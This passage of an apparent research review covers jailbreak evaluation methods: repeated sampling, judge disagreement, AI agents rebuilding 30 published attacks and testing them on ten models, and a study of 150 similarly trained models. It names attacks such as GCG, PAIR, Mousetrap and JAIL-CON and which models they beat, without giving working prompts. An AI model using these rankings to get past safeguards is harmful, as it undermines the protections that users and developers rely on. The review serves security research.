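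A power law lets testers use the success rate after a few tries to forecast the rate after many. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the final rate, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. Their predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible reason. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, the exponent drifted as the number of tries grew. Biroli's model predicts that the exponent slowly rises. If so, a power law fitted to a small number of tries would underestimate the success rate for a large number.

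Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the results of 1,000 tries per request from only 100. They fitted one distribution of p to all the requests, because estimating p separately for each would give p = 0 to any request with no successes in 100 tries, and so predict that it would never be broken. Fitting one distribution reduced the average error from 12.0 points to 1.7. However, the forecasts are of automated judges' verdicts, including any mistakes. If the judges had a false positive rate of 1%, nearly every request would count as broken after 1,000 tries, and an accurate forecast would reproduce that error.

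Feng and colleagues also found that the better attack can depend on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than machine-written suffixes on the first try, but better by the 15th.

### Better prompts or more replies

An attacker with limited computing power can use it to improve a prompt or to sample more replies to that prompt. Attacks such as GCG traditionally use almost all of it on the prompt and sample one reply at the end. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) show in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that this is usually inefficient. One step of GCG takes about as much computation as sampling 92 replies of 256 tokens. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompts from every step, and calculated how well different ways of dividing the computation would have worked.

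Sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation. In some cases, it matched the original attack at about a hundredth of the cost. These are the success rates in percent after 250 steps of GCG:

| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 11 |
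| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 4 | 52 |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each model gives one reply, but less safe when each gives 50. The extra safety training on Llama 2 was meant to make the model go back to refusing after it had begun to comply. This training looks about as strong as the circuit breakers with one reply, but far weaker with repeated sampling.

Much of the attacks' success came from repeated tries. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each step and found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved them. The other attacks seem to benefit mainly from more tries. Even GCG mostly reduced refusals and did not make the remaining answers more harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 replies to the unmodified request gave a success rate of 46%, and sampling 1,000 gave 65%. Success peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply above it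 because the replies became incoherent.

The size of these gains is uncertain because StrongREJECT judged the replies. With 50 replies, it has 50 chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, the kind of error that lowered Best-of-N's score in the human audit.

### Eight attacks under three evaluation procedures

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, examined the number of tries and the choice of judge together. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with 50 AdvBench requests. The first evaluation procedure counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. In the third, Qwen3-30B scored replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, and a score above 0.5 was a success. Averaged over the three models, the rates in percent were:

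| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search for prompts) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
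| Persuasive rewording | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks first under two procedures and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translated Vicuna replies that the classifier's scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal phrase but are useless to an attacker. The classifier rejected every DeepInception reply but accepted many of the translated ones, so it is not simply stricter than the rubric.

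The rubric scores also have problems. Nobody systematically checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels, and the same model wrote the persuasive prompts that scored highest. The attacks also got different numbers of replies per request, from one for GCG to as many as 25 for rewriting.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the budgets for two attacks on Vicuna. Under the rubric, rewriting had scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception had scored 32% with one reply. Rewriting fell to 16% with a single search of up to five rounds, and DeepInception rose to 66% with five replies, so DeepInception went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead. Limiting rewriting to one search removed four of its five starting points as well as most of its replies, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

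DeepInception's increase again shows that requests differ in their chance of success per try. If every request had a 32% chance per try, 85% of requests would succeed at least once in five tries (1 − 0.68⁵), well above the observed 66%.

Finally, the researchers sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 100 times without changing the wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. Sending each request once had scored 0% under all three procedures. With 100 replies per request, the rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

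A false positive rate of 0.7% per reply could produce the 50% on its own, since 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. But when the researchers read the replies themselves, they found a success for about 42% of the requests. Although they describe this check as informal and subjective, it suggests that most of the rubric's successes were real and that Llama 2's refusals made harmful answers rare but still possible.

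### What a test report must state

Another team can repeat a test of this kind only if the report gives:

- the exact model version, any system instructions, and the sampling settings, including temperature, maximum reply length and random seeds
- every request and every prompt, or the code and settings that produced them
- the number of tries per request, how many of them used a new prompt, how many searches ran separately, and what made a search stop
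- whether the rate counts replies or requests with at least one success
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and cutoff, and how often it is wrong when it has many replies to choose from

Nguyen and colleagues also ask for a matched baseline, in which the plain request gets as many tries as the attack. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the attack prompt worked better than repeating the plain request.

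Publishing the verdict on every try helps most, because other researchers can then calculate the success rate for any smaller number of tries and compare two attacks at the same number. Replies may differ when they repeat the test, even at temperature 0 with the same seeds, so the report also needs results from several complete runs to show how much the rate varies by chance.

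## Thirty published attacks rebuilt and run on ten models

Papers on jailbreaks rarely state every setting that another team needs to rebuild the attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from 26 papers dated October 2023 to December 2025, with two variants from each of four papers. They first compared each rebuilt attack's success rate with the published rate, then ran all 30 on the same ten models. They included only text attacks that do not need the target's weights, which excludes GCG, and only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench.

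### How the agents rebuild an attack

A program converts the paper to plain text and downloads the original code if a usable version exists. Three agents, each running on a different language model, then do the work:

- The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and any code and writes a specification with the algorithm's steps, exact prompts, default settings and stopping rules.
- The coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the attack program from the specification and tests it until it runs without errors on at least one request.
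- The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and lists everything missing or changed.

The coder then revises the program and the auditor checks it again, until the auditor finds no deviation or the allowed rounds run out. Eleven of the 30 attacks took five rounds, the most of any. The whole process took 28 minutes per attack on average and never more than 96.

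The auditor is instructed not to read the paper, so it will not catch the planner's misreadings. The choice of planner model also matters a great deal for complicated attacks. When Fang and colleagues switched the planner to Kimi-K2.5, the success rate of GTA, a multi-turn attack built on game-theory scenarios, fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner did less harm, lowering the rate to 94%.

All the attacks share one library for contacting models, retrying failed calls and keeping logs. For the attacks with released code, this cut the total from 22,714 lines to 9,549, a 58% reduction. That figure appears in the paper's conclusion, but the introduction has 42%, which is the share of lines that remained.

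### Classifying attacks by search and packaging

Fang and colleagues classify each attack in two ways. The first is how it searches for a working prompt:

- Single-pass attacks build one prompt and do not search.
- Sampling attacks draw independent variants at random and keep one that works.
- Stateful attacks change their approach from one try to the next using their own records, but ignore the target's replies.
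- Victim-loop attacks read the target's replies and use them to revise the prompt.

The second is how the attack packages the request. It may reword the request in ordinary language, place it in a context such as a story or a role, or write it in a formal structure such as code or a database query. It may also obfuscate the request so the model has to decode it, or combine several of these.

PAIR combines a victim loop with a context. DeepInception puts the request in a context too, but in a single pass. Best-of-N is not in the set, but its random scrambling would make it a sampling attack with obfuscation. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues count the attacks in each combination:

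| Search | Rewording | Context | Formal | Obfuscation | Several strategies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | – | 16 |
| Sampling | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 5 |
| Stateful | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Victim loop | – | 5 | – | – | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 30 |

The two classifications are correlated in this sample, although they are independent in principle. All three formal attacks are single-pass, and five of the six victim-loop attacks use a context. If victim-loop attacks do well, the data cannot show whether the feedback or the context is responsible.

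### How closely the rebuilt attacks matched their papers

For the reproduction test, Fang and colleagues chose one target model from each paper and copied the paper's dataset and attack settings. They used the original judge where they could and GPT-4o otherwise, including for three papers that had used people. The deviation for each attack is

Δ = rebuilt ASR − reported ASR

Deviations from the papers' figures ranged from −16 percentage points for ISA, which rewords requests, to +20 for SATA-MLM, which hides words that the model has to fill in. The mean deviation was only +0.26 points because positive and negative deviations like these largely cancel.

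The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each deviation, does not have this problem. It is 5.7 points if one uses the differences printed in the paper's results table. However, three of those differences do not match the success rates printed beside them:

| Attack | Reported ASR (%) | Rebuilt ASR (%) | Printed difference | Recalculated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2 | 84.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
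| RTS-Attack | 96.2 | 92.0 | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0 | 87.5 | −6.3 | −9.5 |

Recalculating the differences raises the mean absolute gap slightly, to 5.9 points. The headline mean of +0.26 follows from the success rates, but the printed differences average +0.41, so the errors are probably in the difference column.

The plain-language summary of *Jailbreak Foundry* on the conference website describes the rebuilt attacks as "usually matching" the reported rates. That is fair if a match means a difference of five points or less, which 18 of the 30 attacks achieved. Six differed by more than ten points, four above the reported rate and two below it.

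Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Many of the rebuilt rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests per attack. With 50 requests, the Wilson interval around 86% runs from 74% to 93%. The software also leaves a request out of the success rate if a call to a model keeps failing. This raises the rate if the attack would have failed on those requests.

### A repair step for low scores only

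If a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the score reported in its paper, another agent, Claude Code, looked for the cause and patched the program. Fang and colleagues kept the patched version only if it scored at least as high as the original. Attacks that scored above their papers' figures went into the results without a similar check, however large the difference.

The repair step ran on six attacks and improved their average deviation from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the mean deviation across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without the repairs it would have been roughly −1.5. If repairs had brought the four attacks that overshot by more than ten points down to their papers' figures, the mean would have been about −1.9.

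Neither shift is large. The stronger objection is that correcting errors in only one direction favors successful attacks over accurate reproductions. The software page of *Jailbreak Foundry* calls the deviations symmetric, with 16 at or above zero and 14 below, but this one-sided correction produced some of that balance.

Fang and colleagues also treat a higher success rate as better when they test their system's agents. The full system scored 72.4% on ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and puts it inside a scenario. It scored 58.0% without the planner and 56.0% without the auditor, and they take these drops as evidence that both agents are useful. But the ReNeLLM paper had reported 58.9%, so removing either agent brought the result closer to the one they were trying to reproduce. This shows that a success rate is poor evidence of fidelity, not that the programs made without one of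 the agents were more faithful.

A matching success rate is especially poor evidence of a faithful rebuild when the original rate is close to 100%. Half of the 30 attacks had reported rates above 90%, which a different strong attack could also reach. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and checked some programs more directly. They compared the original and rebuilt versions of one attack on three requests, and both versions succeeded and failed on the same ones. They also examined 50 prompts for QueryAttack, and all had the intended structure.

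Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt programs with the original code on eight criteria, and all four passed. ReNeLLM scored 13 out of 16, but its success rate was 13.5 percentage points above the reported rate, so a faithful program can evidently still produce a different result. The judge may be different, the company may have changed the model since, or a minor setting may matter more than it seems to. In the slides, they describe these checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules".

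### What released code adds

Of the 30 attacks, 22 had usable code from the original authors, and the agents rebuilt the other eight from the papers alone. To measure what the code contributed, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the 22 again without it. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without, a difference of 19.8 points. (The five differences they list actually average 20.8.)

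Subtracting each listed difference from the rate with code gives approximate rates for the versions built from text alone:

| Attack | Reported in the paper (%) | Rebuilt from text alone (%) | Rebuilt with the code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| ABJ | 82.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0 | 53.2 | 88.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| GTA | 100.0 | 51.4 | 100.0 |

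Every attack succeeded more often with the code, but only GTA's success rate moved closer to its paper's figure, while the other four moved further away. This comparison is probably biased against the code, because Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks for exceeding their papers' figures by the most. That choice may also have exaggerated the 20-point benefit.

The pattern is similar in the full set, where that selection doesn't apply. The 22 attacks rebuilt with code scored on average 2.0 points higher than their papers reported, and the eight rebuilt from text alone scored 4.5 points lower. The mean absolute gap was larger with code, at 6.2 points compared with 5.2 without. The two groups contain different attacks, so the comparison is loose, but released code seems to raise success rates more reliably than it improves agreement with the paper.

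GTA shows why code still matters. It needs a long program with many details that the paper does not specify. Someone who rebuilt it from the text would have measured about 51% and might have concluded that the reported 100% was wrong. Fang and colleagues find that code mostly supplies details such as default values, prompt formatting and retries. A failed reproduction of a paper without code is therefore weak evidence against the original claim, particularly if the attack is complicated.

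For *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), Chu, Shen and colleagues looked for code from 382 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models, published between November 2022 and November 2024. They found accessible code for only 44% of them. By comparison, 73% of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* had accessible code. Among papers that introduced benchmarks, the figure was 87%.

Accessible code may still not work. Chu and colleagues had two researchers try to run the code for 31 benchmarks, with up to four hours for each, and only 39% ran without changes. One common cause of failure was that benchmark developers had not specified the version of a software library, and a later version broke the program. Researchers then fix the problem in different ways, so their results may no longer be comparable.

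Agents rebuilt eight attacks from published text with an average loss of only 4.5 points, so withholding code, as Icaro Lab withheld its poems, offers limited protection against attackers with similar agents. Withholding code probably hinders researchers more than attackers, since researchers need to match the original closely.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues then ran every rebuilt attack on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. This produced 300 success rates, more than *JailbreakRadar* (2025), which tested 17 attacks on nine models using 160 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues later reread those 160 requests and criticized them.

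All 300 rates depend on one judge, GPT-4o, and judges make different errors on different models. GPT-4o was also a target, so it graded its own replies. Most of the targets were old by late 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023, and GPT-5.1, the newest model the paper discusses, dates from November 2025. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of four leading models of that time.

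Each attack was run with the number of tries and other settings from its own paper. This is reasonable for comparing models under the same attack, but less so for comparing attacks. PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than EquaCode or ReNeLLM, and Nguyen and colleagues had found that changing the number of tries allowed could reverse the ranking of two attacks.

Twenty of the 30 attacks reached a success rate of at least 50% on six or more of the ten models, and 13 reached at least 70% on six or more. The strongest exceeded 90% on as many as eight. An attack first published with results for GPT-4 or GPT-4o was therefore quite likely to work on other models too.

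Some attacks were exceptions, with success rates that varied widely between models. EquaCode, which turns a request into equations and code, succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% of those to gpt-oss-120b. JAIL-CON-CIT, which interleaves two tasks, ranged from 0% on gpt-oss-120b to 94% on GPT-5.1 and 100% on Qwen3-14B. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar spread on a smaller scale, with AutoDAN scoring 0% on Llama 2 and 64% on Vicuna under the StrongREJECT rubric.

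A zero in the grid is weak evidence that a model lacks the weakness, because only the six victim-loop attacks revise their prompts in response to the target. JAIL-CON-CIT scored 0% on gpt-oss-120b, but it might do better if someone adjusted it for that model.

### Why one average is misleading

The grid makes it tempting to give each model a single score, its average over the 30 attacks. For three of the models, the averages and ranges were:

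| Model | Average ASR (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Attacks at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 | 0 | 94 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.1 | 0 | 82 | 15 |

Averaged across the 30 attacks, the success rate against gpt-oss-120b is less than one-eighth of the rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo. That average describes an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random. An attacker who has read the results would pick Mousetrap, which has the model decode the request over several steps. For that attacker, the success rate is 82% against gpt-oss-120b and 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

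The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. RTS-Attack, the only other attack with a high success rate on gpt-oss-120b, hides the request in a crime report for the model to analyze and succeeded 51.1% of the time. Without these two attacks, the model's average would fall from 9.1% to 5.0%. Both date from 2025, so a benchmark that stopped adding attacks in 2024 would have missed the model's two worst weaknesses. RTS-Attack resembles the scholarly disguises in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, which also worked well on this model, so the weakness has appeared in two separate tests.

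Averages for a class of attacks can mislead in the same way. Across all ten models, victim-loop attacks had the highest average, 60.3%, and stateful attacks the lowest, 49.4%. On GPT-5.1, however, sampling attacks averaged 50.9% and victim-loop attacks only 26.8%, while on GPT-4 victim-loop attacks averaged 71.5% and sampling attacks 45.0%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when the attacker can learn something useful from a model's refusals.

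One unusually effective method, JAIL-CON, is a simpler explanation for the reversal on GPT-5.1. Two of the five sampling attacks are variants of it, both from a single paper, and they scored 94% and 90%. The other three must then average about 23.5%, which is below the victim-loop figure, so the reversal is weak evidence about sampling in general.

The contrast is even larger when attacks are grouped by packaging. Formal attacks had the highest average across all models, 66.0%, and rewording had the lowest, 39.3%. But formal attacks averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and only 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Fang and colleagues speculate that commercial assistants are more vulnerable to these attacks because they have to handle code and structured documents well, whereas OpenAI could train a research-oriented open model to be more cautious. The grid is not enough to test this explanation, because the two models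 differ in many other ways and only three of the attacks are formal.

Obfuscation attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time on average against GPT-5.1, but the two JAIL-CON variants raise that figure. The other nine obfuscation attacks averaged about 11%. So knowing that an attack hides its request in a form the model has to decode would not have been enough to predict whether it would succeed on GPT-5.1 almost always or almost never.

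## 150 models trained alike and the prompts that break each

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on one checkpoint of each model, so their results cannot show whether Mousetrap would still have stood out if OpenAI had pretrained gpt-oss-120b again on the same data. Repeating a training run that large would be very expensive, but Chang and colleagues did the equivalent with small models in October 2026. They found that two pretraining runs on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produce models with noticeably different weaknesses.

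### How the 150 models differ

Most of the base models came from *DataDecide* (2025), a project that pretrained models of 14 sizes on 25 data recipes to learn whether small experiments can predict which data will work best at larger scale. A data recipe is a source of text and the choices made in filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing it with other sources. At the largest size, one billion weights, each recipe has three pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed.

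Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. They followed the published Tülu 3 procedure, in which about 13% of the sample conversations concern safety.

Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, producing about 9.6 million replies. WildJailbreak, a public set, supplied 2,000 of the prompts. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench and put 300 harmful requests into 91 templates written by people. The researchers had first removed prompts that overlapped with the training examples.

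A judge model called WildGuard labeled each reply a refusal or a non-refusal. The measure for each prompt is the non-refusal rate, so a model that refuses 5 times in 20 has a rate of 75%. A reply can count as a non-refusal without being harmful or useful.

### Correlating rates that rest on 20 replies

To compare two models, Chang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' lists of 3,212 rates. The correlation is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It is still 1 if one model answers every prompt exactly half as often as the other. The correlation therefore compares which prompts work best on each model, regardless of how often each model answers overall.

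Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation, so even two identical models would fall short of 1. The researchers removed this effect with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. A model's reliability is the correlation one would expect between its rates and those from another 20 replies by the same model. To estimate it, the researchers correlated the rates from the odd-numbered replies with those from the even-numbered ones. Each half has only 10 replies, so they adjusted the result, h, upward:

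ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

If the two halves correlate at 0.90 in both models, the reliability for each model is 1.8/1.9, or 0.947. An observed correlation of 0.77 between the models then becomes 0.77/0.947, or 0.81.

The team tested the correction by repeating the safety training of twelve models with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the processors divided the work. The new models correlated with the originals at 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after it.

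### Agreement with and without a shared pretraining run

These are the average corrected correlations, with the range over individual pairs. A prompt is reliable if it gets a non-refusal at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Correlation | Range | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966–0.994 | 75.0% |
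| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716–0.857 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456–0.863 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the average correlation by 0.173, and a different data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run, so they did not choose their analysis to get this result.

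Models from one recipe, which kept only the top 3% of documents according to a filter for educational text, had an unusually low average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes. For this recipe, changing the data mattered nearly as much as changing the run. The average effect of data may therefore be small because most of the 25 recipes are similar to each other.

The ranking of attacks also depended on the run. Of the 91 templates, the one with the highest average non-refusal rate was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety-training order, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Small samples explain part of this instability, since each template has only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another run 25.3% of the time, compared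 with 2.2% for a model from the same run.

These differences are distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched each of the other 75 models to the reference it correlated with most. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average, compared with about 1% for guessing. Identifying the data recipe was much harder. Using all the prompts, they identified the right recipe for 24 of 50 models from held-out runs.

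### Two more runs from the same seed

The models with a correlation of 0.984 share both a seed and a finished set of pretrained weights. To find out which matters, the team pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and the same order of training text.

The runs still diverged. In a short test, the weights of such runs differed after the first training step, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. By the end of training, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's weights and those of a run with a different seed.

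After safety training, models from the three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For this data recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from the same run at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two figures, but it should have closed nearly all of it if the seed determined a model's weaknesses. New hardware doesn't explain the shortfall, because the two reruns used the same type of processor and still correlated with each other at only 0.851.

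Two further runs combined the starting weights of one original with the data order of another. Pairs that shared only the starting weights and pairs that shared only the data order both correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. All these reruns used a single data recipe, but they suggest that a model's particular weaknesses come from many small chance events in its training run, which a developer cannot reproduce by recording the seed.

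Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, report a similar effect outside jailbreaking. They could change a model's stated favorite animal by leaving certain random numbers out of its training, and the numbers that worked best differed between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

### How strongly each prompt triggers refusal

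Chang and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models by comparing their refusal directions, the patterns of activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The directions were nearly parallel in models from the same run but nearly at right angles in models from different runs, as expected if each run arranges its internal numbers differently. After the researchers rotated one model's activations to line up with another's, removing the first model's refusal direction from the second also made it stop refusing in 11 of 12 cases, by the standard they had set. Models from different runs therefore seem to refuse in a similar way.

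The same prompt can still trigger refusal more strongly in one model than in another. To test whether this matters, the researchers edited a model while it was generating, so that each prompt registered along its refusal direction as strongly as it did in a model from another run. They then measured how much of the gap this closed:

closure = (r after − r before) / (r same run − r before)

In a typical pair, the correlation rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, while models from the same run correlate at about 0.984. The rise of 0.08 closed about 0.49 of the original 0.164 gap, which is also the average closure over the 12 pairings tested. When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before.

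Changing one number per prompt can therefore move about half of the difference between runs. The rest is unexplained, and this experiment also used only one data recipe. An attempt to forecast a run's particular weaknesses from its base model, before any safety training, missed the thresholds the team had set in advance.

### How often a model breaks

The data recipe matters more for a model's average non-refusal rate. It accounts for 49% of the variance in that average between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. The recipe's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%, and it depends on the judge. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share was 23% and the run's was 49%.

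Anyone who compares two data recipes by testing one model of each will often rank them wrongly. Chang and colleagues checked such comparisons against the averages of all six models per recipe, and 23.4% gave the opposite order. The standard error of a recipe's average is

SE = √(σ²_run/R + σ²_safety/(R × S))

where R is the number of pretraining runs and S is the number of safety trainings for each run. The standard deviations are about 2.7 percentage points between runs and 2.1 between safety trainings. A single model therefore has a standard error of about 3.4 points, as large as the typical difference between recipes (3.5 points). Four safety trainings of one base model reduce it to 2.9 points, and one safety training of each of three base models reduces it to 2.0.

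Repeating the safety training takes about 30 processor-hours, compared with 745 for pretraining, but it cannot remove the variation between runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares social bias across the same 25 recipes, using one run of each. If bias scores vary between runs as much as non-refusal rates do, some of the reported differences between recipes will be due to chance.

### How much of the pattern is shared

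The correlation of 0.779 between models with different data and different runs is high, although the study's title, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, emphasizes the differences. Squaring the correlation gives 0.61, so one model's rates could predict about 61% of the variation in the other's. For two runs on the same data, the figure is 66%.

The strongest prompts carried over to other models especially well. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another, using separate replies for choosing and scoring the prompts. A model from another training run on the same data gave non-refusals about 7% less often than the first model, and a model trained on different data about 8% less often. Only 0.4% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on one model and at most one time in ten on a model trained on different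 data.

On an average model, about 22% of all the prompts are reliable. Of the prompts that are reliable on one model, 59% are also reliable on a model trained on different data. An attacker would therefore gain a lot from testing prompts on the first model, although about two in five of the reliable ones would not be reliable on the second.

Much of this agreement comes from some templates being strong everywhere and some requests being easy to get answered. When Chang and colleagues subtracted these two effects from the HarmBench results, the correlation between runs on the same data fell to 0.421, while models from one run still correlated at 0.946. The templates and requests that work are therefore fairly similar across runs, but the combinations that work unusually well are much less so.

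Shared safety training is another source of agreement. All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, so the team replaced those examples with other public safety data and retrained the three base models of one recipe. The correlations were:

| Models compared | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
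| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data altered the pattern of weaknesses more than changing the pretraining run did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They conclude in the abstract that a checkpoint's weaknesses depend "much more on its pretraining run than on its data", but this is true only of pretraining data. The new safety data also lowered the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25%.

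Almost all of the extra disagreement was on the WildJailbreak prompts, possibly because the original safety data included training examples from the same collection and the replacement data did not. On the HarmBench templates, models from different training runs with different safety data still correlated at 0.684, so the shared weakness to those templates does not depend on one set of safety examples.

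The models' pretraining runs also became harder to identify. Using every prompt, the researchers could still match all twelve models trained on the new safety data to their runs, but only by narrow margins. With 50 prompts, only 14% of the matches were correct.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) adds that the data used at the end of pretraining can matter a great deal. The study split one pretraining run into two branches, finishing one on web text and the other on safety-related text. After identical safety training, the two branches refused at different rates. A comparison of whole data recipes could miss such an effect because it does not isolate the data used last.

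There is also evidence of shared weaknesses in much larger models. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. A single success doesn't show how often jailbreaks carry over, and DeepSeek may have used similar safety training for both models.

### Judge errors and the human check

The 150 models had an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% according to WildGuard's labels. Two of the study's authors then labeled 400 replies by hand, without seeing those labels, and found that only 53% of the replies WildGuard counted as non-refusals really were. Correcting for these false positives reduced the average to 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%. Correcting only for false positives is reasonable because WildGuard caught about 98% of the non-refusals the authors identified.

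An error that scaled every rate equally would change the average but not the correlations. A greater danger is that models from the same run give nearly identical replies, so the judge could make the same mistake on both models' replies and exaggerate their agreement. To check this, the two authors labeled 1,200 replies, three from each of four models to each of 100 prompts. By their labels, the average correlation was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs. These figures are lower than the earlier ones mainly because they use three replies per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

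The difference between them is 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. On the same replies, WildGuard gave a difference of 0.203. The effect of the pretraining run is probably real, but WildGuard may overestimate it, and the check covers only two base models. The labeling was also not fully independent, because one of the two labelers had registered the study's predictions, and that person's label prevailed in 214 of the 332 disagreements. Still, each labeler's own labels gave a positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

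### What one checkpoint can show

The largest models in the study have one billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, and the results give no clear basis for predicting the effect in bigger models. With the same data recipe, a new run lowered the correlation less at one billion weights (by 0.171) than at 150 million (0.204) or 300 million (0.211). But with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the effect was larger at one billion weights than at 150 million.

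All the models also come from one family of pretraining runs, with the same left-to-right architecture at each size. The researchers compared them with OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model with nearly the same safety training. Its average correlation with the 150 models was 0.636, below the 0.779 for different recipes within the family. Agreement between unrelated models may therefore be lower still. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* links jailbreak transfer to how similarly two models represent ordinary prompts.

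Testing a single checkpoint is still useful. A company that tests the exact model it releases learns about weaknesses its users will encounter, even if those weaknesses arose by chance during training. The results are less reliable evidence about the training data, the safety method or the next version of the model. If the company pretrains again, even on the same data, it needs to search for jailbreaks again, because the old list will miss some of the new model's weaknesses.

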